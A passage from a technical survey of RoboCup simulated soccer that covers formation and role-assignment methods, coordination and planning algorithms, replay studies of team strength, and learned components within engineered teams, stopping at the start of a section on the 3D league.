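A player that can say only ten characters at a time cannot negotiate during play, so CMUnited, the team from Carnegie Mellon University, planned its teamwork in advance. In *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork*, Stone and Veloso (1999) treat soccer as a task in which agents can communicate freely at certain times, such as before the match, and hardly at all in between. They call what the players decide at those times a *locker-room agreement*.

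The agreement contains several formations, each a set of roles such as left midfielder, and rules for switching between formations. For example, a team that is a goal down with two minutes left might switch to a formation with an extra forward. Every player knows the score and the time, so all eleven can switch in the same cycle without sending a message. Players can also exchange roles. If the left midfielder chases the ball across the field, a teammate can take over the empty role, and the midfielder can take the teammate's.

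*Task Decomposition and Dynamic Role Assignment for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* (Stone and Veloso, 1998) describes how CMUnited also planned ahead for common situations. At a corner kick, for example, each role can have a position and a job before the ball moves. With this system the team reached the semi-finals in 1997, scoring 67 goals and conceding 9 in six games. The same structure also controlled a team of small physical robots that won a separate four-team competition that year, so it did not depend on details of the simulator.

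FC Portugal, the champion of 2000, tied positions more closely to play. Each formation gave a player a home position and a type of behaviour, and the player adjusted its position to the ball. In a simple version of the idea,

target = home position + attraction × ball position

with separate attractions along and across the field. Take the centre of the field as the origin, with x pointing towards the opponents' goal and negative y to the left. A left winger with home position (10, −20) and attractions of 0.6 and 0.2 would run to (22, −18) when the ball is at (20, 10). The whole team then moves up and across with the ball while keeping its shape. Different situations, such as attack and defence, can use different formations.

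FC Portugal's players could also swap positions when this helped the team. Suppose defender A is 15 metres from its own target position and 4 metres from defender B's, while B is 14 metres from its own and 6 metres from A's. They would run a total of 29 metres if they kept their positions, but only 10 if they swapped. Both must make the same decision, or they will run to the same place and leave the other empty. Sharing a rule makes this less likely, but they can still disagree because each defender relies on its own noisy estimate of where the other is.

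A linear formula cannot easily express that a winger should stay wide in midfield but cut inside near the goal. HELIOS's designers instead choose a set of ball positions and specify where all eleven players should stand for each. A program then connects the ball positions into triangles by *Delaunay triangulation*, which tends to avoid long, thin triangles by ensuring that no chosen ball position lies inside the circle through any triangle's three corners. When the ball is inside a triangle, each player's target is a weighted average of the positions specified for that player at the three corners, and a corner's weight grows as the ball approaches it.

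For example, the designers might place number 11 as follows:

| Ball | Number 11 |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (15, −18) |
| (30, 0) | (39, −15) |
| (30, −30) | (42, −24) |

A ball at (20, −10) is in the middle of this triangle, so each corner has a weight of one third and number 11 runs to (32, −19). The target changes smoothly as the ball crosses into the next triangle, because the two triangles share the corners of their common edge. A designer who dislikes the team's shape when the ball is in one area can add a ball position there and leave the shape almost unchanged when the ball is elsewhere.

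Prokopenko and Wang report that HELIOS used the same triangles to map and sort other teams' movements, passing directions and formations, both during and between matches.

### Coordinating choices and planning ahead

Formations determine where players stand but not who passes and who runs. UvA Trilearn, the 2003 champion from the University of Amsterdam, used a *coordination graph* to make those choices. The designers write the value of a joint action as a sum of terms that each depend on only a few players. Two players are neighbours in the graph if some term depends on both.

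The pass on which the independent learners got stuck in the previous section, which depends on the winger's run, also shows how this method works. Number 8 can pass into space or keep the ball, winger 11 can run or stay, and striker 9 can enter the penalty area or hold its position. Number 8's pass and number 9's move into the area are each worth 1 if number 11 runs and −1 if it stays. Keeping the ball and holding position are each worth 0.

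*Variable elimination* finds the best combination by removing one player at a time:

1. It removes number 8. If number 11 runs, number 8's best choice is to pass, worth 1. If number 11 stays, it is to keep the ball, worth 0.
2. It removes number 9 in the same way. Entering the area is worth 1 if number 11 runs, and holding is worth 0 if it stays.
3. Number 11 now compares running, worth 1 + 1 = 2, with staying, worth 0, and runs.
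4. The other two look up their best replies: number 8 passes and number 9 enters the area.

Each player can do this calculation itself, and players whose pictures of the field agree will reach the same answer without communicating. Variable elimination saves a lot of computation when the graph has few connections. Eleven players with four actions each have about 4.2 million (4^11) combinations, but if the graph is a simple chain, variable elimination needs only about 160 comparisons. UvA Trilearn kept the graph small by first assigning roles such as passer and receiver, so that most players took no part in a given decision. The method depends on the designers knowing which players affect one another and how much each combination of actions is worth.

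WrightEagle, from the University of Science and Technology of China, planned further ahead. It treated soccer as a Markov decision process far too large to solve before the match, so it solved only the part it needed during each cycle. According to Prokopenko and Wang, it split the process into a hierarchy of smaller processes and divided the field into areas by which player could reach them. It gave up "the pursuit of absolute accuracy" to search more deeply in the time available.

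WrightEagle's method is known as MAXQ-OP, where OP stands for online planning. MAXQ is an older way of dividing a value function along a hierarchy of tasks. Under the match as a whole come attack and defence, under attack come tasks such as passing and dribbling, under passing comes kicking the ball to a point, and at the bottom are the simulator's commands. The value of choosing subtask a while carrying out task i in state s is

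Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the expected reward during the subtask, and C, the *completion value*, is the expected reward from the rest of task i after the subtask ends.

Suppose number 8 is attacking and can pass or dribble. Neither action brings a reward in itself, so V is 0 for both. The pass has an 80 per cent chance of reaching a position worth 0.10 goals. Otherwise the team loses the ball, which is worth −0.03. The pass's completion value is therefore 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.074. The dribble has a 95 per cent chance of reaching a position worth 0.06, so its completion value is about 0.056. Number 8 chooses the pass and then plans the kick in the same way, one level down.

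Calculating C exactly would mean planning the rest of the attack from every position the pass could lead to. MAXQ-OP instead roughly estimates how each subtask will end. This shortens the effective horizon, because a pass that takes 15 cycles counts as one decision, and an attack of 100 cycles might need only seven decisions. But the estimates come from the designers' knowledge of soccer, and a poor one can distort the whole plan.

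### HELIOS's search for a chain of actions

HELIOS's released code searches ahead too, but only for the player with the ball. Zare, Amini and colleagues (2022) describe its three parts in *Cyrus2D base*. Generators list the possible passes and dribbles from a situation. A predictor estimates the situation each action would produce. An evaluator then scores that situation by the ball's position along the field and its distance from the opponents' goal. The search then continues with actions that could follow the most promising situation, building a tree of possible action sequences.

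A simple evaluator, with all distances in metres, is

score = x + max(0, 40 − d)

where x is the ball's position along the field and d its distance from the centre of the opponents' goal at (52.5, 0). Suppose number 8 has the ball at (20, 5), a position that scores 27.1. Striker 9 is waiting near the goal, but a defender would cut out a direct pass, so the generator leaves that pass off the list. Three actions remain.

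| Step | Action | Predicted ball position | Distance from goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number 8 dribbles forward | (32, 5) | 21.1 | 50.9 |
| 1 | Number 8 passes to number 11 on the left | (36, −22) | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| 1 | Number 8 passes back to number 6 | (8, 0) | 44.5 | 8.0 |
| 2, after the dribble | Number 8 passes to number 10 | (27, 10) | 27.4 | 39.6 |
| 2, after the pass to number 11 | Number 11 crosses to number 9 | (44, −4) | 9.4 | 74.6 |
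| 2, after the pass to number 11 | Number 11 dribbles forward | (42, −20) | 22.6 | 59.4 |

The dribble has the highest score at first, so the search continues from there. Defenders block the way forward, and the only safe action is a pass to number 10, which has a lower score. The pass to number 11 now leads to the highest-scoring situation not yet explored, and from there a cross reaches number 9 for a score of 74.6. The search could go on to a shot by number 9. If it stops here, the best chain is the pass to number 11 followed by the cross, so number 8 makes that pass.

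Number 8 carries out only the first action in the chain. It predicts the later actions without any agreement from its teammates. When number 11 receives the ball, it runs its own search from what it can see, and it may choose a different action if it finds a defender in front of number 9. The predictions are often good because every player runs the same code. Parameter sharing gives a learned team the same advantage.

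The evaluator in this example ignores opponents once an action has passed the initial safety check. Zare and colleagues added a penalty that depends on how many cycles the nearest opponent needs to reach the ball, and the values chosen for it can change what the team does. If a defender is two cycles from number 9 and the penalty for that is 30, the cross's score falls to 44.6. Number 11's dribble, with an opponent one cycle away and a penalty of 40, falls to 19.4. If no opponent can reach the ball within seven cycles after either of number 8's two forward options, the opening dribble now scores highest, at 50.9.

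The penalty consists of seven such numbers, one for each delay from one to seven cycles. Zare and colleagues set them with a *genetic algorithm*, which started with 100 random lists of seven numbers and scored each list by the team's average goal difference over 100 games against opponents drawn from ten teams of the 2021 tournament. It then kept the best 20 lists and made 80 new ones by combining and altering others. It repeated this for up to 100 rounds. If each new list is tested once, a full run takes about 800,000 games.

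### Replaying old teams

Teams publish their programs after each tournament, so researchers can play any two of them against each other thousands of times. *Progress in RoboCup Revisited* (Gabel, Falkenberg and Godehardt) compared the four semi-finalists from each year from 2010 to 2015, when the soccer server hardly changed. Each of the 24 teams played every other team at least 50 times on the same version of the server. The experiment took more than 17,000 matches, or about 120 days of simulated play.

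Newer teams were clearly better. The 2010 teams won only about a fifth of the points against those of 2014 and 2015. Progress was slower than from 2003 to 2007, an earlier period without server changes, which Gabel and Martin Riedmiller examined in a 2010 study. The year-to-year comparisons are based on 240 matches for the earlier period and 800 for the later one.

| | 2003–2007 | 2010–2015 |
|---|---|---|
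| Share of points each year's teams won against the previous year's | 74, 84, 73 and 58% | 66, 56, 56, 66 and 50% |
| Average goals scored, change over the first four years | 3.27 times as many | 1.78 times as many |
| Average goals conceded, change over the first four years | Down by a factor of 8.56 | Down by a factor of 2.59 |
| Share of all points won by the two best institutions | 49.8% | 68.1% |

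Gabel and colleagues found that, on average, a program lost 10 to 20 per cent of its strength each year. After three years it won about 60 per cent of the points it had won against teams of its own year. If teams had improved only by specialising against the previous year's finalists, programs old enough to be forgotten should have started to do better again, but the study found no sign of this. This is good evidence of general progress within the league. However, every opponent in the experiment came from the same competition, so the teams may still share habits that the experiment could not detect.

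The replays also show how much luck a final involves. HELIOS won the 2010 final 2–1, but in 100 replays WrightEagle won 67 times and HELIOS 19. HELIOS won the 2012 final 4–1, but it won only 40 replays and lost 36, with 24 draws, which is too close to establish which team was stronger. In the other four finals from 2011 to 2015, the champion won clearly more replays than the runner-up.

Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues ran about 4,000 games between each pair of the top eight teams of 2016 for *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League* (2017). They rounded the average score of each pairing and awarded three points for a win and one for a draw. Ri-one, third in the tournament, came sixth in the replays, and Oxsy rose from fifth to third. Gliders had beaten HELIOS 2–1 in the final after extra time, but HELIOS averaged 0.4 goals to Gliders' 0.3 in their replays. Both averages round to zero, so the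 pairing counted as a draw. The two teams finished level on points, and Gliders came first on rounded goals.

If goals come independently at those average rates, about 56 per cent of matches between the two end in a draw, HELIOS wins 26 per cent and Gliders wins 18 per cent. Distinguishing a gap of 0.1 goals from chance at two standard errors would take about 280 matches. Gliders played 23 in the whole tournament, against many different opponents. Recent finals have been just as close, with five of the eight from 2017 to 2025 ending 1–0 and one going to penalties.

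Prokopenko and colleagues also played the six champions of 2011 to 2016 against one another, 1,000 times per pair. Their ranking matched the order in which the teams had won their titles, which they took as confirmation of steady progress. But the individual scores contain a cycle. WrightEagle's 2013 program beat HELIOS's 2012 program by an average of 1.9 goals to 0.9, and HELIOS's 2012 program beat WrightEagle's 2011 program by 2.6 to 1.8, yet the 2011 program beat the 2013 one by 3.2 to 2.9. Over 1,000 matches, that last gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though rounding to whole goals turns it into a draw. Results between strong teams are therefore mostly transitive, with some of the rock-paper-scissors cycles that can mislead self-play.

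### Shared code and years of tuning

Few teams write all their code from scratch. FC Portugal built on code that CMUnited had released, and several teams later switched to UvA Trilearn's. In 2010 HELIOS released a major update of its base code, then called agent2d and now HELIOS-base, and Prokopenko and Wang estimate that nearly 80 per cent of the league adopted it over the next few years. Every champion from 2016 to 2025 was HELIOS or a team built on its code. Good teams can do without HELIOS's code, as WrightEagle and Oxsy did, but both had years to develop their own.

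This makes it hard to credit a result to any one idea. A new team that reaches the semi-finals with a learned pass selector also has HELIOS's localisation, interception and kicking. A team that learns everything from the simulator's messages lacks these skills and may lose because of that, even if its tactics are sound. For the 2026 tournament, RoboCup required each team to name its base code and explain what it had changed, and threatened to ban teams that used others' work without credit. The rule makes the reuse public but doesn't require teams to measure how much of their strength comes from it.

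The base code alone is far below tournament standard. The newest HELIOS-base that Zare and colleagues tested won 0.2 per cent of its games, excluding draws, against the 2021 version of Cyrus and none against that year's HELIOS or YuShan. Their own Cyrus2D base won 99.6 per cent of decided games against HELIOS-base but only 0.8 per cent against HELIOS. A learned team that beats HELIOS-base, the usual opponent in research, may still have no chance against a champion.

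Zare and colleagues also tested their changes one at a time, which competition teams seldom do in public. Most of the strength came from existing code. Merging HELIOS-base with another team's improved version of it produced a team that won 98.1 per cent of decided games against the newest HELIOS-base. Adding new rules for blocking, risk and escaping markers raised this only to 98.6 per cent, and the average over all opponents from 48.0 to 48.6 per cent.

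Tuning accounts for much of the rest. Gliders, a joint team of the University of Sydney and the Australian research agency CSIRO, combined human ideas with automated search. Its designers would invent a tactic, such as a rule for when a defender should step forward to catch an attacker offside. A program then varied the numbers in the rule, played thousands of games against a particular opponent and kept the versions that did best. Gliders could switch tactics on or off according to the opponent's name. Prokopenko and Wang, who led the team, estimated that it ran close to 10 million trials over about five years.

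Prokopenko and Wang argue that champions won because of tools of this kind more than any single tactic. They credit CMUnited's success chiefly to software that let its programmers see why a player had chosen an action, and FC Portugal's to an easy way of describing new formations and tactics. Their own earlier team, Cyberoos, relied on simple reactions that were supposed to give rise to teamwork, and it never finished above a tie for ninth place between 2000 and 2003. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on looking back at winners, and nobody has tested it by rerunning a tournament without one team's tools.

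Tuned teams can also fail to adapt when the game changes. In an evaluation round in 2001, the organisers secretly halved the speed of all players on one side of the field. The change was obvious to human spectators, but according to Prokopenko and colleagues, none of the programs could diagnose the problem. Ordinary tournaments do not test how teams handle such changes, because the rules and physics are known months in advance.

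Tournaments test strength against determined opponents under the full rules, with partial views, limited speech and a tenth of a second to act. Engineered teams have done well under these conditions for almost thirty years, but learned teams have rarely entered. In 1997 one team used genetic programming to evolve its high-level decisions, but few others followed. Twenty years later, Michael and Obst found that machine learning in the league was still limited to components and individual skills, and that many teams relied on prepared responses and made real decisions only at a few critical points.

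If each of Gliders' trials was a full match, its designers tuned a team that already had working code over about 60 billion cycles of play. Qin and colleagues' learned teams trained for 30 million steps, about one two-thousandth as much. No tournament has pitted an engineered team against a learned one with the same starting code, amount of practice and years of work.

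## Learned components inside engineered teams

Learned components have helped several 2D teams win world titles, but each did a narrow job, such as reaching a moving ball or predicting who would receive a pass. People chose these jobs, and hand-written code controlled when each component ran.

### Layered learning

In *A Layered Approach to Learning Client Behaviors in the RoboCup Soccer Server*, Stone and Veloso (1998) called it "futile" to learn intelligent play directly from the server's basic commands. They compared themselves to a coach who drills children in ball control before teaching tactics. In their method, *layered learning*, people divide the task into levels and a program learns them from the bottom up. A finished level can help the next by taking part in its training exercises, supplying its inputs, or shortening its list of actions.

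The lowest level was interception. The soccer server of the time showed players the ball only every 250 milliseconds and did not give its speed, so a defender who ran to where the ball appeared to be often arrived too late. In the training exercise, a shooter 20 to 30 metres away kicked the ball at a defender in front of the goal. A defender who stood still stopped 35 per cent of the shots, and one who kept running straight at the ball stopped 53 per cent. To collect data, the defender turned by a random angle and ran, which failed 76 per cent of the time. A small neural network then learned from only the successful attempts. Its inputs were the ball's current distance and angle, and its distance 250 milliseconds earlier. Its output was the angle to turn.

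Stone and Veloso's *Layered Learning and Flexible Teamwork in RoboCup Simulation Agents* describes a defender trained to stop shots. With 750 successful examples, which would take about 3,100 random attempts to collect, the defender stopped 86 per cent of all shots and 91 per cent of those on target. Stone and Veloso report that a geometric calculation did about as well, but they used learning because collecting examples was easier than tuning the skill by hand.

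The next level estimated whether a pass would succeed. A passer kicked to one of three teammates placed at random among four opponents, and every receiver and opponent used the learned interception skill. For each pass, a program recorded 174 facts about the players' positions, along with whether a teammate or an opponent got the ball. It used these records to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction and a degree of confidence. Passes to a random teammate succeeded 51 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 65 per cent when the passer chose the receiver the tree rated best, and to 79 per cent when the tree was most confident.

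At the top level, players learned during matches whether to shoot or which teammate to pass to. Each player learned separately for its own area of the field. Its only inputs were that area and the tree's prediction of whether each pass would succeed, and it considered only passes predicted to succeed. Over about 160 ten-minute games, the learning team clearly outscored a weak opponent, an otherwise identical team that passed at random.

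Splitting the task made learning possible because most of the learning took place on subtasks with quick, clear feedback. An interception or a pass takes a few seconds and either works or doesn't. A goal may follow dozens of decisions by several players, and a learner that saw all 22 players' positions would have to work out from goals alone which positions make a pass safe. The tree had already learned that, so the top level had to handle only a few inputs and actions.

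The disadvantage is that each level inherits the assumptions of the one below. If real opponents intercept better than the trained defender, the tree will overestimate the chance that a pass succeeds. Training against very strong opposition can cause the opposite problem. According to *Two Fielded Teams and Two Experts*, an account of two other early teams, a skill learned before the tournament took needless risks against weaker opponents, who offered easier chances, because its training had assumed worst-case opponents.

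Stone and Veloso combined their learning and teamwork methods in CMUnited, which won its two titles with goal records of 66–0 and 110–0. The hand-written teamwork also made a large difference. In a separate test, a team with flexible positions and planned set plays won 34 of 38 games against an otherwise identical team without them, scoring 5.87 goals a game to 2.16.

*Evolving Team Darwin United* quotes the remark that learning from basic commands was futile and describes an attempt to disprove it with genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining and altering the best ones. The team, Darwin United, used the simulator's basic percepts and actions and never reached a world final.

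### The Brainstormers' duel for the ball

The Brainstormers, three times champions, wanted to avoid such a division. *Brainstormers 2D* (Riedmiller, Gabel and colleagues, 2005) describes the team's final goal as a system that is told only to "win the match" and learns everything else. The team judged this to be beyond the methods of the time. They later estimated, as quoted by Prokopenko and Wang, that one player has more than 1000^300, or 10^900, possible policies in one half. This number shows why the team looked for smaller problems, although it does not rule out learning.

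Prokopenko and Wang list the resulting parts: NeuroKick, NeuroIntercept and NeuroHassle for individual skills, and NeuroAttack for group attacks from two against two to seven against eight. Kicking suits reinforcement learning because only the ball's final speed shows whether the nudge before a hard kick was good. Training an attack is harder because several players must find useful positions at once, but the task is still much smaller than playing a full match.

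The best-documented learned component is NeuroHassle, a policy for taking the ball from a dribbling opponent. *A Case Study on Improving Defense Behavior in Soccer Simulation 2D* (Gabel, Riedmiller and Trost, 2009) describes how it replaced the team's older rule, which sent the nearest player straight at the ball and failed in almost two thirds of attempts.

| Part of the problem | In the duel |
|---|---|
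| State, nine numbers | Distance to the opponent; the defender's velocity (two numbers); the opponent's speed; the ball's position (two numbers); the direction each player faces (two numbers); the angle at the opponent between the defender and the defender's goal |
| Actions | 76 dashes and turns |
| Reward | A small penalty each cycle, a large reward for winning the ball, a large penalty for losing the duel |
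| Length | At most 35 cycles |

Gabel and colleagues trained a neural network with 18 hidden units to learn the value of each state, without discounting. If, for example, the penalty is 0.01 per cycle and winning the ball earns 1, a position from which the defender wins the ball after 12 cycles is worth 0.88, and one that takes 30 cycles is worth 0.70, so the defender learns to prefer the quicker route. To choose an action, the defender predicts roughly where each dash or turn would lead and picks the one that leads to the highest value. It can calculate its own movement from the server's rules but can only guess at the opponent's.

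Each training duel started with the opponent in possession. The opponent started up to three metres from the defender if it was nearer the defender's goal than the defender was, or up to five metres away if it was on the other side. The opponents were single players from other teams' published programs. Of the 16 programs from the 2006 tournament, only five were suitable, because some crashed and others kicked the ball away at once. The defender received exact positions during training.

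The defender learned to win the ball in more than 80 per cent of duels against a WrightEagle player in midfield, and lost fewer than 5 per cent. This took about 8,000 duels, or at most 280,000 cycles, the equivalent of about 47 matches. Qin and colleagues' full teams trained for about a hundred times as long and still lost heavily. The duel was easier to learn because only one player was learning, the opponent's program was fixed, and each duel ended within three and a half seconds.

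Gabel and colleagues then tested the policy against five teams in four areas of the field. Across these 20 combinations, the defender won the ball in 14 to 92 per cent of duels, averaging 62 per cent, and lost at most 20 per cent in any combination. In the remaining duels, time ran out or the opponent kicked the ball away under pressure. In the combination with the lowest success rate, the opponent kicked the ball away 68 per cent of the time, which may still have helped the defending team. The old rule won the ball in just over a third of attempts, so the improvement looks large, but the two figures may not come from the same opponents and situations.

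In real matches, the Brainstormers started about 66 such duels per game. Gabel and colleagues assumed that half succeeded and estimated that the team won the ball at least 30 times per game this way. They called the skill one of the crucial steps towards the 2007 title, but they did not compare full matches with and without it.

The learned policy controlled only the player in the duel. The wider defensive strategy still had to choose that player, usually the nearest one, and make the others mark opponents and block passes. Two defenders chasing the ball might leave an attacker free. The duel skill also depended on this marking, because an opponent with a free teammate could pass before the defender arrived. Gabel and colleagues recommended retraining the policy before each tournament to keep up with changes in other teams.

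### Cyrus and the cost of noisy views

Cyrus won the 2021 title with 19 wins, two draws and no losses. Its neural networks mostly predict what other players will do, to make up for noisy views of the field.

In *CYRUS Soccer Simulation 2D Team Description Paper 2021*, Zare, Sayareh and colleagues (2021) measured how much this noise hurts a team's performance by playing an earlier version of Cyrus against HELIOS's 2019 team 500 times in each of three conditions.

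| Information used by Cyrus's players | Games won | Goals scored | Goals conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noisy views | 7% | 0.45 | 2.13 |
| Exact information for choosing passes, dribbles and shots only | 25% | 1.59 | 2.09 |
| Exact information for everything | 73% | 2.72 | 1.19 |

With exact information and the same tactics, the team went from losing by an average of 1.7 goals to winning by an average of 1.5. About two thirds of the improvement came only when the players could also use exact information for running, positioning and defending. Partial observation is therefore a major difficulty even for a well-engineered team, and a learning experiment that gives its players exact positions avoids much of the problem.

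Cyrus's pass predictor is meant to recover some of the information lost to noise. To collect training data, Zare and colleagues ran the simulator in a mode that sends both noisy and exact information. Cyrus's hand-written search, based on that of HELIOS, chose an action using the exact information, and a network then learned to predict that choice from the noisy information. This is supervised learning, so the network can acquire the search's soccer knowledge but gets no reward signal indicating when a different pass would have been better.

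In one use of the predictor, the player with the ball looks first at the predicted receiver if it lacks accurate information about that teammate. With this change, Cyrus's average against HELIOS rose from 0.45 to 0.89 goals, and its share of wins, excluding draws, rose from 8.2 to 17.5 per cent.

*Improving Dribbling, Passing, and Marking Actions in Soccer Simulation 2D Games* (Zare, Amini and colleagues, 2024) describes the team that won the title. The team's predictor used 738 numbers about the ball and players to identify the pass receiver. With exact information it was right in 76 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the order of the players in the input, and with noisy views it was right in 64 to 68 per cent.

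Another network predicted where a nearby opponent would be one cycle later. Cyrus used it for a new kind of dribble, in which the player first makes a small move, such as a turn or a light touch, to mislead the defender. The existing code did not predict the defender's movement, so it treated the defender's position as more uncertain after the small move and rejected many of these dribbles that were safe.

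| Version of Cyrus | Wins against YuShan | Wins against Persepolis |
|---|---|---|
| Original dribble | 77% | 88% |
| New dribble without the network | 76% | 85% |
| New dribble with the network | 80% | 90% |

Neither the new dribble nor the network was useful without the other, so it makes little sense to ask how much of the gain came from learning alone. The overall gain is also small. If each percentage comes from 1,000 games, an improvement of two or three points over the original dribble is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

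Cyrus's marking in 2021 used no learning. Ten defenders can be assigned to ten opponents in 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways, and players with slightly different views can easily choose different ones. Zare and colleagues cut the number to 6!, or 720, by dividing players into groups and letting each consider only its three best options. Cyrus conceded 0.33 goals a game in the main round in 2021, compared with 0.9 in 2019. Other parts of the team and its opponents had also changed, so the drop does not isolate the effect of marking. Still, Zare and colleagues' main evidence of better defence concerns a hand-written method.

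### Getting free of markers

After winning the title, Cyrus's developers used the pass predictor to help players without the ball get free of their markers (Zare, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2022, *CYRUS Soccer Simulation 2D Team Description Paper 2022*). A player without the ball uses the network to predict the two most likely passes from the player who has it, then the passes that might follow, until it has a tree of ten situations. If the player appears in the tree as a receiver, the tree shows which teammate is likely to pass to it. The player then checks 24 points around itself, at distances of two, four and eight metres, and moves to one where it could receive that pass before an opponent arrived.

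For example, number 9 has the ball and number 10 is marked. The network predicts passes from 9 to 7, 7 to 5, and 5 to 10. Number 10 therefore looks for a place where it can receive a pass from number 5 and ignores the line to number 9. Hand-written code builds the tree and checks the points.

Zare and colleagues trained this version of the network on three million examples from 10,000 games against YuShan's 2021 team. They then played six versions of Cyrus against the same team for 1,000 games each. The "simple rule" in the table predicts the passer from distance and position. The "Voronoi" method finds open space by dividing the field into the areas nearest each player.

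| Method of getting free | Goals scored | Goals conceded | Goal difference | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 39.7% |
| Simple rule | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 41.7% |
| Voronoi | 1.08 | 0.76 | 0.32 | 43.4% |
| Simple rule and Voronoi (the 2021 champion) | 1.04 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Network | 1.13 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 45.8% |
| Network and Voronoi | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 45.8% |

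With about two goals a game, the standard error of the gap between two versions' goal differences is about 0.06. The network's advantage of 0.17 over the champion's method is probably real, but its advantage of 0.11 over the Voronoi method alone is less certain. The champion's method was barely better than none, so even a title-winning team can contain parts that contribute little.

This is one of the league's better tests of a learned component, because the rest of the team stayed the same. But the network trained and played against the same opponent, so the result does not show how much it would help against other teams. Zare and colleagues planned to train a more general version.

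Cyrus's developers also worked on correcting the players' views directly. In *Observation Denoising in CYRUS Soccer Simulation 2D Team For RoboCup 2023*, Sayareh, Zare and colleagues (2023) recorded both noisy and exact positions in 400 games and trained networks to estimate an unseen player's current position from the last five cycles of observations. The best was an LSTM, a network with a memory for sequences, and its estimates were generally closer to the true position than the last position seen. The developers warned that accuracy may fall when a team changes its formation or strategy.

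A year later, Zare, Sayareh and colleagues used geometry instead of learning in *Observation Denoising in CYRUS Soccer Simulation 2D Team For RoboCup 2024* (2024). Their method calculates the area a player could have reached since the last view and keeps only the part that agrees with the new observation. This improved estimates of opponents' positions by an average of 5.4 centimetres. That is small compared with the uncertainty in the server's reports, where a reading of 20.1 metres can correspond to any true distance within a two-metre range. Neither study measured the effect on match results.

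### Evolutionary tuning

The automated tuning of Gliders, described in the previous section, worked on the whole team instead of training one skill. Each version of the team was a list of "design points", which ranged from single numbers, such as how much risk to take with a pass, to complete rules, such as one for an offside trap. Scoring whole teams avoids the problem of deciding which action deserves credit, but each score takes many matches.

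According to Prokopenko and Wang, Gliders won 19 of its 23 games in 2016 and scored 62 goals to 13. In an evaluation round that year, only two of 18 teams, Gliders and HELIOS, beat the previous champion, WrightEagle. Fractals, the 2019 champion, reused part of Gliders' code and also used evolutionary methods. These results support automated tuning in general, but they come from complete teams, so they do not show how much the search contributed and how much came from the tactics that people gave it.

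### Learned decisions in physical robots

A recent hybrid team gave learning a larger role, though outside the simulation leagues. *Reinforcement Learning Within the Classical Robotics Stack* (Labiosa, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a team built for the five-a-side division of RoboCup's Standard Platform League, in which every team uses the same model of small humanoid robot, the NAO. The researchers took vision, localisation and walking from B-Human, which had won the league's main division in 2023. They then used PPO to train four decision-making policies and wrote a rule by hand to choose among them.

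| Policy | When the rule chose it | What the policy controlled | Training simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning | A teammate was closer to the ball | Walking and turning, or standing still | Simple |
| Near-goal | The robot was near the ball in the opponents' goal box | Walking and turning | Detailed |
| Ball duel | An opponent was within half a metre of the ball | Walking and turning | Simple |
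| Mid-field | In all other cases | The direction of a kick made by an existing routine | Simple |

Labiosa and colleagues used two simulators. The simple one represented robots as rectangles without legs, so training across the whole field was fast. The detailed one modelled the robot's body but was so slow that full-field training would have taken weeks for a single robot, so they used it only near the goal, where small movements matter most. There the robot learned to bump the ball in with small sideways steps, which was quicker than stopping to kick.

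Two near-goal policies, one from a simple simulator and one from a detailed simulator, had to score with a goalkeeper and a defender in the way. In simulation, the policy from the simple simulator scored in 62 of 100 attempts and the one from the detailed simulator in 60. On physical robots, the first scored in 4 of 10 attempts and the second in 9 of 10. Testing only in simulation would have missed the benefit of the detailed simulator.

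In another test on physical robots, the team with all four policies scored in 6 of 10 attempts against a weakened defender and goalkeeper. It scored in 0 of 10 without the mid-field policy, 3 of 10 without the ball-duel policy and 4 of 10 without the near-goal policy. With so few attempts, only the drop from removing the mid-field policy is clear.

The team won its division in 2024, winning seven of its eight games and outscoring opponents 39 to 7. It beat the same opponent 2–1 in its first game and 8–0 in its last. Between matches, the developers adjusted the rule that chose among the policies, for example by using the near-goal policy in a larger area after that policy had worked well. A single network would have been harder to adjust this way.

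Labiosa and colleagues did not train one policy end to end because they expected it to take too much computation, given the 20-minute games, complex rules and need for several robots to coordinate. They did not run an end-to-end experiment to test this. Their system also avoided much of the multi-agent problem. They trained the mid-field and near-goal policies with one robot and the ball-duel policy with two, all without opponents. Hand-written code decided which robot went to the ball and where the others should aim to stand.

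### Can learning supply the rest?

A tournament title is weak evidence for the value of any one learned part, and weaker evidence that these teams are steps towards a fully learned one, with each new part replacing more hand-written code. Stone (1998) warned in *Layered Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* that a win can't be credited to any single feature unless the two teams are otherwise identical, so Stone judged the separate methods by controlled experiments, not by CMUnited's titles.

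Controlled tests such as Cyrus's show that a learned component helps a particular team against a particular opponent, but not that learning could replace the code around it, since that code often made the learning possible. Cyrus's pass predictor learned from the choices of a hand-written search. The Brainstormers' defender learned to win duels only after people had defined what a duel was, when it ended and who should fight it. Successful components are also a biased sample, because developers have good reason to drop the ones that make their team worse.

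These teams are equally weak evidence that learning could not supply the rest. Their developers avoided end-to-end training because they doubted it would work with the methods and computers they had, and such judgements go out of date. Tournaments also favour hybrid teams, because a developer with working code and a few months to prepare can improve one skill at little risk, whereas a fully learned team would have to match years of accumulated work before it could win.

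None of these studies ran a more direct test, which would be to start with a strong hybrid team and replace its hand-written parts with learned ones, one at a time, retraining the other learned parts after each change. If the team became much weaker when its marking or positioning was learned, for example, that would show where the difficulty lies better than any championship title could.

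## The 3D league: learned movement under a designed team strategy

Learning has replaced much more hand-written code in the 3D league than in the 2D league, but nearly all of the replaced code controlled movement. In the best-documented teams, the robots learned to walk, kick, dribble and get up after a fall, while people still designed the formations, roles and most of the tactics. The league is therefore good evidence that robots can learn the movement skills soccer requires, but much weaker evidence that they can learn teamwork.

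### Controlling a humanoid body

A 2D player moves by sending dash commands, but a 3D player has to coordinate its joints to go forward without falling over. In *UT Austin Villa 3D Simulation Soccer Team 2019*, MacAlpine, Torabi and Stone (2019) call this low-level control of more than 20 joints the league's main challenge.

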